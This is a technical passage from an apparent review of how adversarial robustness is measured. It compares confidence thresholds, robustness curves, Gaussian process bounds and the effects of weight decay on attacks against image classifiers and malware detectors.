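Stutz and colleagues choose the highest threshold that still accepts at least 99% of the clean inputs a network classifies correctly. They set it using 1,000 held-out test images, none of them attacked. The word "calibrated" in the name of their training method refers to low confidence on attacked images, not to temperature scaling.

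They then extend the usual robust error, the share of test inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake. Let c(x) be the network's highest class probability for x, f(x) its predicted class and τ the threshold. Writing 1[…] for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, their measure is

RErr(τ) = Σ max 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y and c(x + δ) ≥ τ] / Σ max 1[c(x + δ) ≥ τ]

Both sums run over the test inputs, and each maximum is over all changes δ within the attack limit, including no change. The numerator counts the inputs that an attacker can get both misclassified and accepted. The denominator counts those that the attacker can get accepted, whether the prediction is right or wrong. With τ = 0, the network accepts everything and the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

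*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) similarly counts an attack on a system with a detector as successful only if it changes the prediction and escapes detection. A standard ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms, does not credit a classifier when an attack fails to change its prediction. The robust error does, because such an attack adds nothing to its numerator.

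For the inputs on the diagonal, the 99% rule sets the threshold at the score of (0.802, 0.802). An L2 limit of 0.9, which is very large in a unit square, makes the difference between the classifiers visible.

| Classifier | Confidence threshold | Distance from (0.1, 0.1) to an accepted error | Robust error without rejection | Robust error with the 99% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.2% | 0.81 | 100% | 90% |
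| A halved | 74.2% | 0.81 | 100% | 90% |
| B | 87.4% | 0.99 | 100% | 17% |

The rule gives A and A halved different confidence thresholds but the same robust error. An attack with a limit of 0.9 can flip every label, but it can't move most inputs far enough past B's boundary for B to accept them.

Rejection can also reverse a ranking of real networks. Stutz and colleagues compared their method with standard adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. The table gives robust errors, in per cent, under one strong attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

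| Data set | Training method | No rejection | 99% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| SVHN | Confidence-calibrated | 91.0 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence-calibrated | 95.0 | 63.0 |

On SVHN, an attacker can fool the confidence-calibrated network far more often, but the network rejects many of those mistakes because its confidence in them is low. The order also held when Stutz and colleagues took each image's worst result over seven attacks, with errors of 56.0% and 39.1%. On CIFAR-10, rejection removes most of the gap but doesn't reverse the order.

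The robust error includes mistakes on clean inputs, so a classifier close to chance can't get a good result just because its decisions are hard to change. The classifier with 64 equal weights would have a robust error of at least about 46%. But the measure does not count an attack that only causes a rejection as an error. Lowering the 99% setting to 98% or 95% improved the robust errors only slightly, while the networks rejected considerably more clean images.

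### Robustness curves

Each method so far gives a single distance or error rate. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the error rate against the attack limit instead. For a limit ε, a robustness curve shows the probability that some input within ε of a random test input gets the wrong label. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and never falls as ε grows, and the weight scale does not affect it.

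Risse and colleagues tested the two CIFAR-10 networks that swapped ranks as part of a larger comparison. The table gives the robust errors of all four networks whose creators had trained them for robustness.

| L∞ limit | Adversarial training | Provable defence | Margin method with adversarial training | Margin method for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
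| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training drops from first place to last. Adding a few more limits doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of limits with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier has lower error at every limit on the first list and the second has lower error at every limit on the second list.

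For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally, by an amount that depends on the weights. Two curves that cross under one norm therefore need not cross under another. A and B show this if the first feature determines the label and half the test inputs are split between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), with the other half split between (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5).

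| Attack limit | A, L2 | B, L2 | A, L∞ | B, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In L2, A is more robust than B at a limit of 0.30, but B is more robust at 0.50. In L∞, B does not have a lower error than A at any limit. Halving A does not change any of its curves.

A curve can also show that a network was tuned to one limit. Risse and colleagues saw a bend near 0.1 in the curves of two networks trained against L∞ changes of 0.1, on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just beyond that distance from the data. Such a network would do well in a test at 0.1 and much worse at a slightly larger limit.

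*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until accuracy falls to zero. An attacker with no limit can always replace the input with a real example of another class, so if an unlimited attack fails, it must contain a mistake. When there is room for only one number, the paper suggests reporting the mean or median distance to an adversarial example. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise treats the curve as the main evaluation tool, and estimates it with attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input.

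### Extending the curves to confidence thresholds

Risse and colleagues vary only the size of the attack. One could also vary the confidence threshold and plot how often an attacker can cause an error that passes it. Stutz and colleagues already plot robust error against the threshold for one attack limit, but if confidence is on the horizontal axis, the plot again depends on the scale of the weights.

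An attack that starts at (0.1, 0.1) with an L2 limit of 0.9 can reach 94% confidence in the wrong class for A, 79% for A halved and 82% for B, so A halved appears the most robust. Each confidence threshold can instead be labelled by the share of clean test inputs it accepts. For both A and A halved, the attacked input passes any threshold that accepts at least 59% of the clean inputs. For B, even a threshold that accepts all the clean inputs rejects the attacked one. Using acceptance rates as the axis therefore removes the effect of scale and shows B as the most robust.

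Results at several thresholds already exist for object detectors, which locate objects in images. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports attack success rates for detectors on photographs that each contain one person. The rates below, in per cent, are for three detectors that can look for objects described in words.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
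|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

YOLO-World is the most vulnerable of the three at a threshold of 0.1 and the least vulnerable from 0.2 upwards. Attack success rises with the threshold, which suggests that these attacks work by lowering the detector's confidence in a real object, unlike attacks that must produce a confident wrong answer. The reversal could reflect a real difference in robustness, or 0.4 could be a demanding threshold for one detector and an easy one for another. Plotting attack success against the share of people each detector finds in unaltered photographs would help separate these explanations.

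### Which method fits which question

The last two columns give the distance from (0.1, 0.1) to the attacker's target. B leads by the same proportion in every row because A's and B's scores for inputs on the diagonal have the same order and relative spacing. The methods can disagree on data where A's and B's scores have different distributions.

| Method | Question it answers | A and A halved | B |
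|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | How much must an input change before its label flips? | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Boundary distance divided by κ | How large is that change compared with the distance between the classes? | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Median-confidence matching | How much must an input change to get a typical score for the wrong class? | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Calibration, then a 95% threshold (at 97% accuracy) | How much must it change to get a confidence that would be justified on clean data? | 0.85 | 1.04 |
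| Threshold accepting 99% of correctly classified clean inputs | How much must it change to cause an error that a usable system would accept? | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Robustness curve | How does the error rate depend on the attack limit? | a curve | a curve |

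## What regularisation does to robustness once scale is removed

Percentile thresholds and boundary distances prevent low confidence from being mistaken for robustness. A penalty can still make a classifier harder to fool by changing the direction of its weight vector, and experiments are needed to measure how much this helps on real data. Smith and colleagues ran such experiments with percentile thresholds, comparing logistic regression with Gaussian process classifiers, in which a setting called the lengthscale has much the same effect as a penalty.

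### How a Gaussian process computes a score

A Gaussian process classifier has no weights for individual features. It has a weight αᵢ for each training point xᵢ instead, and its score for an input x is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Statisticians call this score the latent mean. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. Smith and colleagues mostly use

k(x, x′) = v exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

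which equals v when the inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The lengthscale l determines how quickly it falls. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 in a single feature and agree in all the others. Their similarity is 0.14v at a lengthscale of 0.5, 0.88v at 2 and 0.995v at 10.

With a long lengthscale, the score changes smoothly and almost linearly over the range of the data, so the classifier behaves much like logistic regression. With a short lengthscale, the score can rise and fall between neighbouring training points. The lengthscale alone doesn't determine how far a feature can move the score, because training may produce larger weights αᵢ that compensate for a flatter kernel.

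Far from every training point, all the similarities are close to zero, so the score is too, and the confidence returns to 50%. This doesn't happen with a linear classifier, whose score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary.

### Bounding what each feature can do

The percentile procedure requires a measure of how far each feature can move the score. For logistic regression, this is exactly the feature's absolute weight. For a Gaussian process, it depends on where the input starts, so Smith and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds for every starting point. For each feature, they calculate the most that moving it could raise each training point's term in the sum that gives the score. They add up these increases, giving less weight to training points that differ from the input in its other features, and search for the values of those other features that make the total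 largest. They use the resulting limits in place of the absolute weights.

The limit can be far too high because the terms may reach their largest rises at different places. Smith and colleagues describe four training points in a row, each with a weight of 1 and little overlap between their kernels. Moving along the row can raise the score by about 1, but adding each term's largest rise gives a limit of 4. To lower the limit, they cut the feature's range into slices and treat each stretch of the path separately. With three slices, the limit for a path from the first to the last drops below 1.5.

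Slicing can change the result even when the classifier stays the same. One Gaussian process, trained on 400 credit applications, had a percentile gap of 2.132. Without slicing, the calculated limit on how far one feature could move the score was 2.48, which is larger than the gap, so an attack on a single feature couldn't be ruled out. Six slices lowered the limit to 2.08, which raised the guaranteed minimum number of features an attack must change from one to two. A hundred slices lowered the limit to 1.88, but the calculation took 335 seconds instead of 49.

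The input count for a Gaussian process is therefore a guaranteed minimum. The count for logistic regression is calculated directly from the weights and is usually exact when an attacker can choose any starting input. If the Gaussian process has the higher count, its lead is probably real, but a lower count may only reflect a loose bound.

### Gaussian processes against logistic regression

The table gives Smith and colleagues' results for five data sets. They trained on 100 points for each except the three clusters, where they used 50.

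| Data | Features | Input count, Gaussian process | Input count, logistic regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 5s, 8 × 8 pixels | 43 | at least 3 | 2 | over 80% against about 70% |
| Credit applications | 14 | at least 3 | 1 | fairly high for both |
| Banknotes, genuine or forged | 4 | at least 2 at some lengthscales | 1 | depends on the lengthscale |
| Spam | 57 | no protection | no protection | over 85% for both |
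| Three artificial clusters | 8 | at least 2 | not applicable | 96% against chance |

On the handwritten digits, the Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 2 was both more accurate and harder to fool than logistic regression. Its lead in accuracy needs some caution, because logistic regression scored 70% in this comparison but 84.5% in Smith and colleagues' example with C = 1, on what appears to be the same task. The comparison left out 21 pixels that hardly varied, which shouldn't reduce accuracy much. A different sample of images or a different penalty could explain the drop, but Smith and colleagues don't discuss it.

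The credit result is also hard to interpret. A Gaussian process with a long lengthscale is nearly linear, so it should do about as well as logistic regression. Smith and colleagues suggest that the two classes may be compact, so that changing one input can't move an applicant from one class to the other. But both classifiers had the same data, so compactness alone doesn't explain the difference between them. It might help the Gaussian process more because its score levels off outside the clusters, while a linear score keeps rising as a feature moves to its extreme.

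For spam, changing a single feature might be enough to cross the gap with either classifier. Both classifiers beat the 60% accuracy of always guessing the larger class. Smith and colleagues suspect that the structure of some data makes protection difficult. The range of the features may be part of the problem. If a word is rare in most emails but very common in a few, its allowed range is much wider than the difference between typical emails, and an attacker can use that whole range.

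In the artificial data set, the three clusters lie along the diagonal of an eight-dimensional cube, and no linear boundary separates the classes. Logistic regression did no better than guessing. The Gaussian process was 96% accurate, but its percentile gap was only 0.321. If the thresholds were equally far from zero, they corresponded to confidences of 46% and 54%, so a fixed threshold of 95% would have made this accurate classifier look impossible to fool.

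Smith and colleagues proved that changing one feature moves this classifier's score by at most 0.220. This is less than the gap of 0.321, so an attacker has to change at least two features. The largest single-feature change found by brute-force search was 0.144, so the true maximum lies between 0.144 and 0.220. If it is below 0.1605, half the gap, the attacker needs to change at least three.

They made a similar check on a classifier for images of 0s and 1s, with a lengthscale of 4. The bound guaranteed that an attacker would have to change at least three pixels. An attack on 470 confidently classified test images succeeded on some by changing only five, so the true minimum is three, four or five.

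The attack had to allow for the way a Gaussian process score falls back to zero far from the training data. A standard method picks the pixel with the steepest effect on the score and sets it to an extreme value. That often moved the image so far from the training data that the classifier became unsure of both classes. Smith and colleagues instead searched the pixel's whole range for the value that changed the score most.

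### What happens as the lengthscale grows

The clearest evidence on regularisation comes from changing the lengthscale while keeping the task the same. Smith and colleagues trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of 0s and 1s at the full 28 × 28 resolution, using the 475 pixels that varied enough to be useful. The last column divides the gap by the count, which gives a lower bound on how far the most influential pixels can move the score, on average.

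| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Percentile gap | Guaranteed input count | Gap divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.154 | 90.5% | 12.525 | 15 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.916 | 76 | 0.065 |
| 21.544 | 100% | 3.534 | 44 | 0.080 |
| 46.416 | 99.0% | 2.541 | 58 | 0.044 |

As the lengthscale grows, the gap shrinks steadily to about a fifth of its original size. The count rises from 15 to 76 because the influence of the top pixels falls about thirteenfold while the gap falls by a factor of 2.5. If only the scale of the scores had changed, each pixel's influence would have shrunk in proportion to the gap and the count would have stayed at 15. The extra smoothing at a lengthscale of 10 also gives better accuracy than the shortest lengthscale.

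The pattern doesn't hold beyond a lengthscale of 10. At 21.544 the gap is 28% smaller, but the average influence of the top pixels is about 24% larger, and the guaranteed count falls to 44. The count rises to 58 at the longest lengthscale, where accuracy drops by one percentage point. Smith and colleagues don't explain the dip. Part of it may come from the bound, which may be looser at some lengthscales than at others, so these figures can't establish that the classifier at 10 is the hardest to fool.

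With a fixed threshold of 5.889 for the gap, the longest lengthscale would look more than 16 times as robust as the shortest, whereas the percentile counts differ by a factor of less than four. At the shortest lengthscale, the 15 most influential pixels have an average limit of at least 0.835, so the top eight are enough to reach 5.889. At the longest, the limits of the top 57 add up to less than 2.541, an average below 0.045. No other pixel has more influence than these, so reaching 5.889 would take at least 133 pixels.

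Confidence explains much of the difference. If the percentile thresholds are equally far from zero, they correspond to about 99.8% confidence at the shortest lengthscale and 78% at the longest. With a fixed threshold of 95%, the smoother classifier would have to be more confident than it is on most of its own training images.

The high counts are also largely due to the task. In the 2019 version of the paper, Smith and colleagues tested the same two digits at 15 × 15 pixels and found that attacks on both logistic regression and the Gaussian process had to change many pixels, probably because 0s and 1s are so easy to separate. The counts for 3s and 5s, a harder pair at a lower resolution, were two and three.

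### Simpler and rougher classifiers

Besides changing the lengthscale, Smith and colleagues simplified the Gaussian process by replacing the training points with a small number of artificial ones, called inducing points, chosen to summarise them. They did this partly to tighten the bound, which loosens as the number of points in the sum grows. The table shows the effect on the classifiers trained on 400 credit applications.

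| Inducing points | Accuracy | Percentile gap | Most that one feature can move the score | Guaranteed input count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | 1 |

With ten inducing points, the limit for one feature is 53 times the gap. To check whether such a large value meant the calculation had broken down, Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of inputs that differed in one, two or three features. With six or more inducing points, some single-feature changes crossed the gap, so these classifiers are vulnerable. With two inducing points, the researchers found no successful attack on fewer than three features. The simplest classifier is therefore the hardest to fool here, though its accuracy is three percentage points lower.

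Handwritten 3s and 5s showed the same trade-off, but with a larger loss of accuracy. With two inducing points, the guaranteed count was three and accuracy was 78%. With five, the count was two and accuracy was over 90%. Using fewer inducing points didn't always help, though. On the harder task of separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the guaranteed count reached two only with 128 inducing points, the largest number tried. Smith and colleagues suspect that the placement of the points was partly responsible, since the method places them to fit the classifier's scores, without regard to robustness.

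Changing the kernel can also make the scores rougher without adding any points. The exponential kernel has a sharp peak at each training point, where the usual kernel is rounded. On a set of small digit images, the two kernels gave accuracies of 76.5% and 74% respectively. With the usual kernel, one pixel could move the score by at most 1.88, less than the gap of 2.439, so an attacker had to change at least two pixels. With the exponential kernel, the limit of 5.744 exceeded the gap of 3.182, so there was no such guarantee. The looser approximation needed for the exponential kernel accounts for some of this difference, but Smith and colleagues attribute most of it to the steeper scores.

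### Why a short lengthscale can also look robust

Smith and colleagues conclude that more regularisation usually gives better guarantees, but the banknote data are an exception. On these data, the Gaussian process with the shortest lengthscale was both more accurate and more robust than those with intermediate lengthscales. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because the predictions return to zero away from the training data. Changing one measurement of a forged note may move it into a region with no training points, where the classifier is not confident in either class, so the attack does not reach the upper threshold.

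Suppose a Gaussian process has five features and two training points. One point has every feature at 0.25 and the label −1, and the other has every feature at 0.75 and the label +1. By symmetry their weights are equal and opposite, so every input gets the label of the nearer training point. This is true at every lengthscale, so changing the lengthscale doesn't change any labels.

| Lengthscale | Changes needed to flip the label of the −1 training point | Changes needed to cross the percentile gap |
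|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 |

At a lengthscale of 10, the score is almost linear, and an attacker can cross the gap by changing three features. At 0.1, an input has a score as extreme as a training point's only if it is almost identical to that point, so the attacker has to change all five features. Yet at both lengthscales, raising two features of the −1 training point to 1 flips its label, although at 0.1 the confidence in the new label is indistinguishable from 50%.

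Percentile thresholds remove the effect of any change that keeps all inputs in the same order of score. A new lengthscale changes that order, so two classifiers with identical labels can still get different counts. This can't happen with logistic regression if the boundary stays in place, because the score then depends only on the distance from the boundary. With curved classifiers, an evaluator interested in labels also needs to measure the distance to the boundary. In the banknote case, the extra protection matters if a machine refuses notes it is unsure about, but not if it accepts every note with a positive score.

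Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, analyse the extreme case where the kernel is so local that no training point resembles any other. If such a classifier is allowed to reject inputs, it can accept only those within a fixed radius of a training point. Assuming that every input within that radius truly belongs to that point's class, no adversarial example can exist. But the classifier has learned nothing beyond the training points. Grosse and colleagues prove that to learn anything more, it must label inputs outside those regions, where the guarantee no longer applies.

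They also attacked Gaussian processes with different lengthscales on four security data sets and two sets of images. Highly optimised attacks tended to fool the classifiers with short lengthscales, while simpler attacks worked better on the smoother classifiers with long lengthscales. A test that used only one kind of attack could therefore have made either kind of classifier look more robust.

### Uncertainty about the score

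A Gaussian process also calculates a variance for each score, which is larger where training points are scarce. The full method averages the logistic function over the range of plausible scores, and a larger variance moves the resulting confidence towards 50%. Smith and colleagues leave the variance out of their bound and use only the latent mean.

They argue that the bound remains valid because including the variance can only make the change in confidence smaller. This is true when an attack crosses the decision boundary, because the confidences before and after it are on opposite sides of 50% and the variance moves both towards 50%. Other changes can become larger. Suppose an input moves from a score of 2 with a variance of 25 to a score of 3 with no variance. Its confidence rises from 88% to 95% if the variance is ignored, but from about 65% to 95% if it is included. An attack that causes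 a confident misclassification always crosses the boundary, so the bound still covers the attacks it was meant for.

The variance could also distort the percentile thresholds. An extreme training point in a region of high uncertainty might have a latent mean far from zero but a confidence close to 50%. The threshold would then be unrealistically hard to reach, and the classifier would look more robust than it is. Smith and colleagues consider this unlikely because the variance at training points is usually small and because, with their usual kernel, the latent mean tends to be near zero wherever the uncertainty is high.

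Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020) do include the variance in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*. They calculate the lowest and highest confidence a classifier gives anywhere in a region around a test input. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the region into smaller parts and discards those that can't contain the extreme value, until the answer is as precise as the user wants. It works for several classes and for the usual norms. However, each result covers only one region, whereas the bound of Smith and colleagues covers every possible input.

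Using this method, Blaas and colleagues found that adversarial examples existed where a standard attack, which follows the slope of the score, had found none. This happened on one artificial data set and on images of 3s and 8s. At the artificial test point, the slope led away from the decision boundary, so making the attack larger didn't help. A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier with a curved boundary is robust.

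Blaas and colleagues also compared two ways of approximating the distribution of scores. The Laplace approximation, which Smith and colleagues use, fits a bell curve around the most probable scores. Expectation propagation fits the distribution as a whole and is usually more accurate. Blaas and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest confidence near each of 50 test inputs. By this measure, classifiers were about five times as robust with expectation propagation as with the Laplace approximation on two data sets, and the advantage was smaller on spam.

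This measure depends on the scale of the scores, so the comparison can't distinguish a classifier whose labels are harder to change from one that is less confident. Blaas and colleagues also test whether any input in the region gets a different label. That test avoids the problem because the variance can never move a confidence across 50%.

### Linear classifiers at the boundary

Boundary distance shows more directly how the L2 penalty affects labels. Tanay and Griffin used it in an experiment on 3,645 support vector machines. For each of the 45 possible pairs of handwritten digits, they trained a classifier at each of 81 penalty strengths, with multipliers from 0.1 to 10 million, using 3,000 images per class.

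Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, test error was lowest with an intermediate one, and adversarial distance was largest with a strong one. An engineer who starts with too weak a penalty can therefore strengthen it and gain both accuracy on new images and distance from the boundary. Further robustness reduces accuracy only once the penalty passes the point of lowest test error. Training error cannot be used to find that point, because it rises throughout as the penalty gets stronger.

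How much regularisation helped depended on which digits were being separated. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the images vary little. For 7s and 9s, which are hard to tell apart, this could leave the boundary very close to the data. The problem was much less severe for 0s and 1s. The strongest penalty misplaced some boundaries, including the one between 1s and 8s.

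Megyeri found a similar conflict with logistic regression on images of 3s and 7s, using about 6,000 images per class and holding out a sixth of the data for testing. As the penalty grew stronger, the normalised distance to the boundary, which accounts for the number of features, kept increasing, while accuracy tended to fall. The plotted accuracies all lie between 94.5% and 99.5%, so the loss was at most about five percentage points. The pattern was similar at four resolutions, from 10 × 10 to 36 × 36 pixels.

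The conflict between accuracy and robustness almost disappeared on artificial data. Megyeri drew two classes from round clouds of points with a standard deviation of 2 in every feature, one centred at 0 in every feature and the other at 1. The plane halfway between the centres is the most accurate boundary and also gives the largest average distance. With 100 features, it classifies 99.4% of new points correctly. One penalty can therefore serve both aims, and in almost every setting training came close to the best value of each. This shows that robustness doesn't always require a loss of accuracy. The loss on the digits depends on how the data are arranged, and in particular on the unusual images that a weakly regularised classifier bends its boundary to fit.

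The penalty also affected how long training had to run. Accuracy settled much earlier than the normalised distance. On the artificial data, with a weak penalty and many features, the loss became so flat that the algorithm had little to guide it. With no penalty, the algorithm stopped before reaching the best boundary, even under a stopping rule a million times stricter than a common default. On the digits without a penalty, the distance peaked during training and then declined as the weights kept growing. Two classifiers with the same accuracy and the same penalty can therefore differ in robustness because one stopped training earlier.

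Neither experiment measures how many features an attacker must change, and a larger distance doesn't guarantee a larger number. When attackers can alter only some of the features, how evenly the classifier spreads its weight across them matters more. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* on Drebin, a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps. Its features record whether an app contains certain strings, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a call that reads the device's identifier.

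Each feature is either 0 or 1, so adding or removing a string changes the score by that feature's weight. An attacker who can make only a limited number of changes will start with the most heavily weighted features that can be changed without breaking the malicious code. Demontis and colleagues trained a version with more evenly distributed weights and report that it withstood attack better than existing methods, including others designed for security.

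An attack on Drebin has to move the score across the boundary, so smaller weights alone can't explain the improvement. The improvement came with a slightly lower detection rate on unaltered apps. Demontis and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who can't see the detector's weights may train a substitute and change the strings that most affect its score, but will need more changes if the substitute ranks the strings differently from the detector.

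## How score scale misleads attacks on neural networks

Neural networks can also be trained with an L2 penalty, usually called weight decay. With plain gradient descent, it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. How much this shrinks the network's scores depends on the network's design, and the size of the scores can determine whether an attack succeeds.

### Weight decay as a temperature

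A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use this property to work out what happens when every weight in a network of l layers shrinks by the same factor λ. Each layer contributes one factor of λ, so the scores z(x) become

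λ^l z(x)

Multiplying every weight by λ in a network of l layers has the same effect as dividing every score by a temperature of 1/λ^l, and it doesn't change the predicted labels. In a four-layer network, reducing every weight by 10% multiplies the scores by 0.66, equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5. In a 32-layer network, it multiplies them by 0.034, equivalent to a temperature of about 29.

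Galloway and colleagues ignore the biases. For the result to hold exactly, the bias in the first layer would have to shrink by λ, the one in the second layer by λ², and so on. Real training also shrinks some weights more than others, so it can move the boundary as well as the scale. And a network has no single weight scale. Tanay and Griffin write the score near an input as

s(x) ≈ ‖∇s(x)‖ d(x)

where ∇s(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature, and d(x) estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around x. The gradient's length plays the part of ‖w‖, but it varies from one input to another. Weight decay tends to reduce it everywhere, though not by the same factor.

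### Layers with normalisation after them

The comparison with a temperature fails in most large modern networks because they contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for example, takes a unit's outputs over a batch of inputs, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the unit's weights halve, its outputs are 1, 2 and 3, which normalise to the same three values, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before.

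Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, express this as

L(αu, v) = L(u, v)

where L is the training loss, u stands for the weights with normalisation after them, v for all the other weights, and α is any positive number. Shrinking u changes neither the scores nor the labels. It does change how training proceeds, because the loss curves more sharply around small weights. Halving u quadruples the curvature in those directions, and gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. Li and colleagues found that strong weight decay caused sudden jumps in the training loss of an image classifier and of a language model with 187 million parameters. Small digit classifiers showed the same jumps with normalisation but not without it.

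The output layer normally has no normalisation after it, so its weights still set the scale of the scores. If every other layer is followed by normalisation, and the normalisation layers' own settings stay fixed, shrinking all the weights by 10% lowers the scores by 10%, however deep the network is. Weight decay strength is therefore a poor guide to a network's score scale, and an evaluator has to look at the scores themselves.

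### Weight decay and robustness in small networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried penalising the sum of the absolute weights and found no benefit. Tanay and Griffin later tested weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They trained two copies that differed only in weight decay, which was 0.0001 for one and 0.1 for the other. The test error was 1.6% with the low decay and 1.2% with the high one.

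Tanay and Griffin matched the median confidence of these two networks before attacking them, so a uniform difference in score scale can't explain the results. They attacked one image of each digit, trying to make the network classify it as the next digit. The network with higher weight decay needed larger changes, and those changes made more sense to a human viewer. However, the comparison used only ten images per network. Tanay and Griffin also warn that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more non-linear, and suggest paying more attention to the scale of the scores during training.

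Galloway and colleagues compared weight decay with adversarial training. For a linear classifier the difference between the two is easy to write down. The worst L2 change of size ε moves each training point straight towards the boundary, so the point's score on the correct side becomes

‖w‖(y d(x) − ε)

Adversarial training subtracts ε from every distance, whereas weight decay changes ‖w‖, the factor that multiplies the distance. If ε is larger than most of the distances, nearly every point counts as misclassified and training becomes unstable.

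They tested both on logistic regression with images of 3s and 7s, under an L∞ attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier result by Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

The adversarially trained classifier did best against the attack used in its training. But Galloway and colleagues reduced its accuracy to chance by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to their maximum, while the classifier trained with weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks. In separate runs from a random start, error under the L∞ attack was 43% with an L1 penalty on the weights and 64% with an L2 penalty. Clean error was about 4% for both. This agrees with the rule of penalising the dual of the attack's norm.

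The CIFAR-10 experiment tested a four-layer network without normalisation against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss and pulls the input back inside the attack limit whenever it leaves. Weight decay usually raised accuracy under attack by three to six percentage points at L∞ limits below 16/255. Above that limit, the network without weight decay did better, although its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

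Galloway and colleagues also compared the small network with a 32-layer one that others had trained adversarially. The large network was more accurate under L∞ attack up to a perturbation limit of about 40/255, five times the usual limit. When 26% of the pixel values were swapped at random, the small network kept an accuracy of 63.1% and the large one 31.7%. The small network has 0.4% as many parameters and an eighth of the depth, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of weight decay, unlike the comparison between two versions of the small network.

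### Why large scores can stop an attack

PGD usually works by raising the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the network's confidence in the correct class y. This is the same charge that logistic regression uses. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input,

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_j ∇z_j

where z_j is the score of class j and the sum runs over the wrong classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so the p_j in the sum add up to 1 − p_y. Every term therefore shrinks towards zero as the confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. This is saturation.

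For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient at an input of class +1 is (p − 1)w. Classifier A has weights (6, 1) and bias −3.5. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the boundary 0.46 away from the input (0.9, 0.9).

| Classifier | Score | 1 − p | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halved | 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.60 |
| A | 2.8 | 0.057 | 0.35 |
| A × 5 | 14 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
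| A × 10 | 28 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Suppose an attack adds the gradient to the input at each step. It crosses the boundary in two steps for A, in one step if A's scores are halved, and in about 390 million steps if they are multiplied by 10. In the last case, an evaluator who stops after a hundred steps will record the input as safe.

PGD normally avoids this problem by using only the sign of the gradient for each feature, so that a tiny gradient moves the input as far as a large one. Rounding can defeat it all the same. Neural network software commonly stores numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits, and a probability then rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17.3. With steps of 0.05 and an L∞ limit of 0.45, the attack flips A's label after nine steps. For A × 10, p − 1 comes out as zero and the input never moves. (Code that computes 1 − p directly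 from the score postpones the failure to scores of about 100.)

A test with a fixed confidence target of 95% makes classifier A look impossible to fool when its scores are halved, and a cross-entropy attack can do so when they are multiplied by 10. The fixed target therefore favours strong regularisation, while the attack can favour weak regularisation, even though these classifiers agree on the label of every input.

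### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

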